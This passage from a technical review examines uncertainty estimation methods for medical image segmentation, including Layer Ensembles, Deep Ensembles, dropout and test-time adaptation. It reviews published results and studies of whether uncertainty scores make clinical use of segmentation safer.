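The dose-prediction study by Tilman and colleagues gives the clearest figures on speed. Their Layer Ensembles model processed 55 patients in about 17 minutes, or 19 seconds each. The ten-network ensemble took 75 seconds per patient, and Monte Carlo dropout, with 20 passes, took 159. Dropout's uncertainty had a correlation of 0.62 with the errors, only slightly better than the other two methods. The weighting of the heads in training mattered more. With equal weights, as in the original method, the predicted doses were significantly less accurate than those from dropout. The best version gave the final output half the weight in the total loss, and its accuracy was not significantly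 different from dropout's.

Results on blood vessels in retinal photographs are mixed. *Uncertainty-Aware Retinal Vessel Segmentation via Ensemble Distillation* (Fadugba, Manescu and colleagues, 2025) proposed training one network to imitate an ensemble. It used Layer Ensembles as a baseline on two datasets, FIVES (200 test images) and DRIVE (20 test images).

| Method | FIVES Dice | FIVES NLL | DRIVE Dice | DRIVE NLL |
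|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.886 | 0.032 | 0.805 | 0.077 |
| Deep Ensembles | 0.891 | 0.027 | 0.790 | 0.074 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.885 | 0.031 | 0.816 | 0.054 |
| Layer Ensembles | 0.849 | 0.033 | 0.800 | 0.056 |

On FIVES, Layer Ensembles scored almost four Dice points lower than a single network and were no better calibrated. The method may be poorly suited to thin vessels, because early heads work from coarse features and can blur structures only a few pixels wide. Fadugba and colleagues don't say which heads they included, and a better selection might have narrowed the gap in Dice.

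On DRIVE, Layer Ensembles had a better NLL than Deep Ensembles, but Deep Ensembles is a weak baseline there, with worse outlines than a single network's. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) also found Deep Ensembles significantly worse on DRIVE than test-time augmentation, which runs altered copies of an image through one network. On FIVES and a set of skin images, Deep Ensembles was significantly better than test-time augmentation.

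The endoscopy benchmark comes from *Uncertainty Estimation for Safety-critical Scene Segmentation via Fine-grained Reward Maximization* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which segmented images from keyhole gallbladder surgery and from endoscopic submucosal dissection, an operation that removes growths from the lining of the gut. One test measures whether uncertainty rises when the images are corrupted. Its PR score appears to divide the uncertainty on corrupted images by that on the originals, so a score of 1 would mean no change. Wizwand's *Tissue Segmentation on Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection (ESD) OOD corrupted (test)*, a page that collects published results, lists 1.09 for Layer Ensembles, 0.96 for Deep Ensembles and 1.78 for the paper's new method. For the gallbladder images, Wizwand's *Tissue Segmentation on CholecSeg8K corrupted (test)* lists 1.00, 0.92 and 1.85 for the same three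 methods. Layer Ensembles took about a third as long as Deep Ensembles on both datasets.

By this measure, neither ensemble flagged unfamiliar images well, even though Yang and colleagues gave the new method an advantage by tuning it on corrupted validation images to raise this kind of ratio. The result counts against the idea that disagreement between heads automatically reveals such images.

*LEXU* (Abutalip, Saeed and colleagues, 2026), a more recent single-pass method, aims instead for uncertainty that reflects where experts disagree, so it trains a network on outlines by several experts. Abutalip, Saeed and colleagues report that its uncertainty correlates with expert disagreement 55% better for whole images and 23% better for pixels than that of state-of-the-art techniques. The abstract doesn't name those techniques, so the gains don't show that LEXU outperforms Layer Ensembles. LEXU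 also needs several annotations per image, while Layer Ensembles needs one.

### How Deep Ensembles performs in 2026

The value of Layer Ensembles depends partly on how good Deep Ensembles, the method they are compared with, still are. In *Lost in the Folds*, Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026) point out that many studies use the name "Deep Ensembles" for something else. In seven of the ten segmentation papers in their survey that claimed to use the method, each network was trained on a different part of the data. Kushibar and colleagues describe a true Deep Ensemble, but Tilman and colleagues describe theirs as trained on different subsets, so their comparison may not be with a true Deep Ensemble.

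Kirscher and colleagues then trained both kinds of ensemble, with five networks each, on MRI scans, CT scans and retinal photographs. The outlines were nearly equal in quality, but the true Deep Ensembles were significantly better calibrated on all three datasets. To detect failures, the researchers ranked images by the pairwise Dice between members. For the Deep Ensembles, the average error over all outlines was 0.148 on MRI, 0.064 on CT and 0.068 on the photographs, and the AURC was 0.093, 0.044 and 0.055. Ranking by disagreement thus lowered the error by 19% to 37% compared with a random order. The ensembles trained on different subsets had AURCs within 0.004 of those of the Deep Ensembles, and the differences were not significant.

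An ensemble's benefit over a single network can be small on familiar images. Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, trained three networks on brain tumour scans, which took about 29 hours each. On 271 test cases, the ensemble raised the Dice score by only 0.003 to 0.007 and modestly improved calibration. The disagreement among its networks was more useful when the scans were degraded. It rose by 31% under severe blur and by 23% under severe uneven brightness, where the single network's uncertainty rose by only about 5%. The disagreement became a little less accurate at locating the wrong voxels as the damage increased, so it was better for flagging a whole scan than for locating the errors within it.

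## Whether an uncertainty score makes clinical use safer

Lekadir's group presents uncertainty scores as a way to make automatic segmentation safer in the clinic. The argument runs across several papers and has four steps:

1. Segmentation models fail silently.
2. An uncertainty score can flag these failures.
3. Clinicians check the flagged outlines and correct them.
4. Clinicians then have better grounds to trust the system.

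In *Leveraging Epistemic Uncertainty to Improve Tumour Segmentation in Breast MRI*, a 2024 study from the group, Joshi, Osuala and colleagues give another reason for concern about single outlines. Radiologists often outline the same tumour differently, so a model that shows only one outline gives its user "a false sense of certainty" even when that outline is reasonable.

Most of the group's experiments concern the second step. The quality-control curves in the Layer Ensembles paper count every flagged outline as corrected, so they don't test the third.

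Whether a score makes care safer also depends on what it replaces. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outlines are poor, the score flags 84 of them, and clinicians correct all 84, leaving 16 poor outlines in use. That is a large improvement over no checking. But if clinicians used to check all 1,000 and caught 90 of the poor ones, reviewing only the flagged outlines saves time and lets 16 poor outlines through instead of 10.

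### What the FUTURE-AI guideline asks for

Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues (2025), in *FUTURE-AI*, published 30 recommendations for trustworthy AI in healthcare. Kushibar and Joshi are among the authors. The consortium behind the guideline has 117 experts from 50 countries, and every recommendation passed the final vote with less than 5% disagreement. These are the ones that bear on the safety argument:

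| Subject | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Provide calibrated estimates that inform users how confident the results are |
| Quality control | Monitor inputs and outputs continuously, for example for missing values and implausible results |
| Human oversight | Build in ways for people to check for errors and overrule the AI |
| Human factors | Test the tool with its users in real settings, including for automation bias |
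| Clinical value | Show benefit over current care and absence of harm, for instance in a randomised trial |

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output with too little scrutiny. The guideline recommends all five practices for research tools and highly recommends them for tools meant for clinical use.

The request for uncertainty estimates is one sentence in the recommendation on quality control. It specifies no method, cut-off or acceptable calibration error. This is consistent with the consortium's decision to discard many early proposals that prescribed particular methods.

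The Layer Ensembles uncertainty score, AULA, ranks outlines, but a radiologist can't tell from a value of 4.2 how likely an outline is to be wrong. To follow the recommendation for calibrated uncertainty, a developer would have to convert AULA into a probability, for example by recording how often outlines with similar values turned out to be poor.

The guideline's example is a calibrated estimate for each patient or data point, which is a demanding standard. *Budget-Aware Uncertainty for Radiotherapy Segmentation QA Using nnU-Net* (Brioso, Mondo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that a model can look acceptably calibrated over a whole dataset and still be unreliable for individual patients.

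FUTURE-AI records what a large group of experts considers good practice. It reports no trial in which uncertainty estimates prevented errors, and under its own recommendation on clinical value, a hospital would need such evidence before relying on the estimates.

### Removing uncertain pixels from breast MRI outlines

Joshi and colleagues tested whether uncertain pixels are in fact wrong. They trained a 3D U-Net on 153 breast MRI scans and tested it on 30. For each test scan they produced 5, 10 or 15 predictions with Monte Carlo dropout, and they combined the predictions by three rules:

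- Hard voting labels a pixel as tumour if most of the predictions do.
- Soft voting averages the probabilities and labels the pixel as tumour if the average is above 0.5.
- Uncertainty-aware voting also requires the standard deviation of the probabilities to be below a limit, either 0.05 or 0.02.

Three invented pixels show how the rules differ:

| Five predicted probabilities | Mean | Standard deviation | Hard voting | Soft voting | Limit 0.05 | Limit 0.02 |
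|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.22 | tumour | background | background | background |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.04 | tumour | tumour | tumour | background |
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.11 | tumour | tumour | background | background |

Uncertainty-aware voting can only remove pixels from the soft-voting outline, so it helps when a network marks too much tissue. Joshi and colleagues say theirs usually did.

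Two radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience, rated how hard each tumour was to outline. By their average rating, 20 test cases were easy and 10 were hard. These are the results with five predictions:

| Method | All, Dice | All, MHD | Easy, Dice | Easy, MHD | Hard, Dice | Hard, MHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prediction without dropout | 0.787 | 11.17 | 0.822 | 12.08 | 0.716 | 9.34 |
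| Hard voting | 0.795 | 7.44 | 0.837 | 7.44 | 0.711 | 7.43 |
| Soft voting | 0.792 | 8.53 | 0.833 | 8.92 | 0.712 | 7.75 |
| Uncertainty-aware, limit 0.05 | 0.797 | 5.09 | 0.842 | 4.95 | 0.709 | 5.35 |
| Uncertainty-aware, limit 0.02 | 0.799 | 4.31 | 0.845 | 4.10 | 0.706 | 4.73 |

Over all 30 cases, the stricter limit cut the boundary error by more than half, a statistically significant change. The gain in Dice was small and not significant, and hard voting, which ignores the size of the disagreement, had already achieved two thirds of that gain. Joshi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the removal of wrongly marked tissue, which in their example images lay near the tumour and looked brighter because of the contrast agent.

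Joshi and colleagues switched off the usual clean-up, which can keep only the largest connected region, to isolate the effect of uncertainty. That simpler step might have removed some of the same regions, so the experiment doesn't show how much uncertainty adds to a system that already has the clean-up.

In the hard cases the boundary error also fell, but so did Dice. With only ten cases, none of these changes was significant, but the example images show a plausible cause for the drop in Dice. The voting rules removed uncertain pixels that had been correctly labelled, cutting into one tumour with a faint, fuzzy border and deleting the smaller parts of another that was scattered across the breast.

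Both measures understate the danger of such deletions. Dice penalises a missing pixel and an extra one equally, whereas a surgeon or radiotherapist may regard missed cancer as far worse than too wide a margin. A clinician who saw the uncertain regions could have kept them, so the hard cases are a reason to show the uncertainty to a person rather than act on it automatically. Neither approach helps when the network gives a tumour a consistently low probability. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recover missed tumour.

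### Confidence where radiologists disagree

In the same study, six breast radiologists outlined two tumours, one a compact mass and the other a diffuse "non-mass" tumour. They differed in how closely they followed the border, whether they included the tissue between bright areas, and whether they counted dead tissue inside the tumour.

For the mass, six predictions made with the training dropout rate were nearly identical. The radiologists disagreed about the dead tissue in the middle and ambiguous tissue at the top, but the network was confident in both places. The network's uncertainty matched the radiologists' better for the diffuse tumour. The network and the radiologists agreed on the largest area, and both were less certain about small regions beside it.

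Joshi and colleagues trace the difference to the training data, which contained only one outline per tumour. These outlines included dead tissue, so the network learned to include it consistently. Its confidence reflected one annotation convention, so the uncertainty score would not alert a radiologist who followed a different one.

Varying the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.5 produced disagreement that looked more like the radiologists'. At 0.5, the network left out the dark centre of the mass. Joshi and colleagues suggest that different rates may imitate different levels of knowledge. But there were only two tumours, and a high dropout rate also makes the network worse, so the resemblance could easily be a coincidence.

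### Retraining on confident labels

The group later used uncertainty to adapt a model to a single patient. In *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation via Multi-View Co-Training* (2025), Joshi, Osuala and colleagues address the drop in performance when a network meets scans from another hospital. Their method, MuVi, works as follows:

1. The trained network segments the new scan from three viewing directions.
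2. MuVi calculates the entropy of each prediction and keeps only low-entropy labels. The limit is 0.4 for the direction with the highest resolution and 0.2 for the other two.
3. It combines the labels it has kept into one provisional outline.
4. The network trains on this outline for one pass through patches of the scan, with extra terms that reward agreement between the three views.
5. After segmenting the scan, the network returns to its original weights before the next patient.

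When entropy is measured in bits, a limit of 0.4 accepts tumour labels with a probability above about 0.92, and a limit of 0.2 accepts those above about 0.97.

The researchers trained the network on scans from one US centre and tested it on 30 cases from each of two other collections. On TCGA-BRCA, which comes from four US centres, Dice rose from 0.625 without adaptation to 0.681 with MuVi. When MuVi averaged the three predictions without regard to entropy, Dice was 0.634 and the boundary error was worse than without adaptation. Choosing confident labels therefore accounted for most of the gain in Dice.

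On the second collection, ISPY1, the main version did not change Dice, which stayed at 0.659, but it reduced the boundary error. A version with a different method of normalisation (rescaling the signals inside the network) raised Dice by about 0.04. The paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons, and Dice varied widely between patients, with standard deviations above 0.2.

MuVi shows that low entropy can identify labels that are good enough to learn from, but it also removes the clinician from the process. If the network is confidently wrong about a region, the error becomes a training target, and the adapted network may be even more confident about it. Regulation could be another obstacle, because MuVi changes the model for every patient. Lekadir and colleagues note that current rules prevent changes to a model after release, because such changes would invalidate the manufacturer's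 original validation.

### How many failures a cut-off catches

In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an uncertainty cut-off for flagging unreliable outlines of infected areas in spinal MRI. They estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout and counted an outline as unreliable if its Dice score was below 0.80. They chose the cut-off on 160 patients from one hospital, balancing missed failures against false alarms, and then applied it unchanged to 50 patients from two others.

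The cut-off flagged 84.3% of the unreliable outlines and missed about one in six. About one in ten of the outlines that passed as reliable was unreliable. No whole number of cases out of 50 or fewer gives exactly 84.3%, so the figure is probably a percentage of something other than patients, such as image slices.

Duan and colleagues warn that the cut-off applies only to their model and type of scan, and that other scanners or networks would need a new one. They excluded 90 of the original 300 patients, including 34 whose scans had severe metal artefacts and 18 with very small lesions. A network is more likely to fail on such scans, so the result does not show how well the cut-off would work where a warning matters most.

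Brioso and colleagues studied whether uncertainty can flag errors within a scan. They segmented the lymph nodes and spleen on CT for a treatment that irradiates bone marrow and lymph nodes throughout the body. If the outline omits part of the target, that part may receive too little radiation and the cancer may return. The scans have hundreds of slices, too many for a clinician to check fully. The researchers therefore measured how well the most uncertain voxels, up to 5% of the total, coincided with errors.

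Brioso and colleagues improved calibration with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This halved the calibration error of a single network, from 0.062 to 0.031, and left its Dice score at 0.838. But with only two labels, the scaling doesn't change which voxels rank as most uncertain, apart from ties. A network can therefore become much better calibrated without becoming better at showing a clinician where to check. The flagged voxels matched the errors best when the team combined scaling with the predictions of several copies of a network saved during training.

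A budget of 5% is also a large number of voxels. The average scan in the study has about 62 million, so 5% is about 3 million, or 13,000 per slice. No budget helps with errors that have low uncertainty. Brioso and colleagues warn that a model can produce seemingly confident outlines of complex targets while missing clinically relevant regions.

### The MAMA-MIA challenge did not score uncertainty

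Competitions influence what developers build, and Lekadir's group runs one on breast MRI. Garrucho, Joshi and colleagues (2026) report its results in *The MAMA-MIA Challenge*. Teams trained their models on scans of 1,506 patients in the United States, and the organisers tested the models on scans of 516 patients from Spain, Poland and Lithuania. Half of each team's score came from performance, which for segmentation meant Dice and boundary error. The other half came from fairness, measured as consistency across age, menopausal status and breast density.

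The score had no term for uncertainty or calibration, so a team gained nothing by identifying its doubtful outlines. An empty outline received a Dice score of 0 and the maximum boundary error, which penalized teams for declining to segment a scan. At least three of the five best teams averaged several networks and could have measured how much the networks disagreed with little extra work.

The results suggest that such a measure would have been useful. The winning team reached a Dice score of 0.736, compared with 0.687 for the organisers' baseline. Failures occurred mainly in small, diffuse and low-contrast tumours and in breasts with implants, and the teams' outlines differed most on ambiguous lesions. Garrucho and colleagues conclude that these lesions need "uncertainty-aware or interactive strategies".

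The challenge's second task involved predictions about patients rather than tumour outlines, but it shows how uncalibrated confidence can mislead clinicians. Teams predicted from the scan whether chemotherapy before surgery would eliminate all signs of the invasive tumour, which happened in about 28% of patients. Among the patients to whom one leading model gave its highest probabilities, the average prediction was about 0.70, but only 33% had this outcome. A clinician who trusted the 0.70 would have greatly overestimated these patients' chances.

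### Whether clinicians act better when they see uncertainty

Lekadir has long argued that accuracy alone doesn't earn trust. In a 2022 interview with Nicholls, *Building trustworthy AI systems for cancer imaging*, he said that accuracy and robustness were "not enough" and called for fairness, explainability and the involvement of clinicians. He did not present uncertainty scores as the solution.

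*Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI*, a 2025 paper by Goisauf, Cano Abadía, Lekadir and colleagues, complicates the fourth step of the argument. Drawing on a workshop with 14 academic experts, they describe trustworthiness as a relationship that involves people, their expertise and their institutions, rather than a feature of a tool. They also say that trust depends on useful information and on "balancing knowledge with acceptable uncertainty". On this view, a score can contribute to trust, but a hospital still has to decide how much uncertainty to accept and who is responsible for the remaining errors.

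Duan and colleagues directly tested how uncertainty maps affect clinicians. Nine physicians, from residents to senior doctors, each reviewed 30 spinal scans with the network's outlines. For half of the scans, they also saw an uncertainty map. The sample contained equal numbers of high-, medium- and low-quality outlines.

With the map, the average trust rating rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and the physicians finished their reviews significantly faster. Residents benefited most. In five cases where the network had clearly failed, the map marked the wrong regions in 80% of instances.

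A safe tool would raise the physicians' trust in good outlines and lower it in bad ones, but their average trust across all outlines can't show whether that happened. Faster review is also ambiguous, because the physicians may have found the errors sooner or looked less carefully at areas the map marked as certain.

The experiment measured trust, perceived quality and time, but not whether the physicians' corrected outlines were more accurate. Brioso and colleagues cite earlier radiotherapy studies in which uncertainty information drew attention to critical regions and shortened editing, which supports the third step in terms of efficiency. A more informative test of safety would have physicians correct the same kinds of outline with and without the map, and would include outlines with errors where the map shows no uncertainty.
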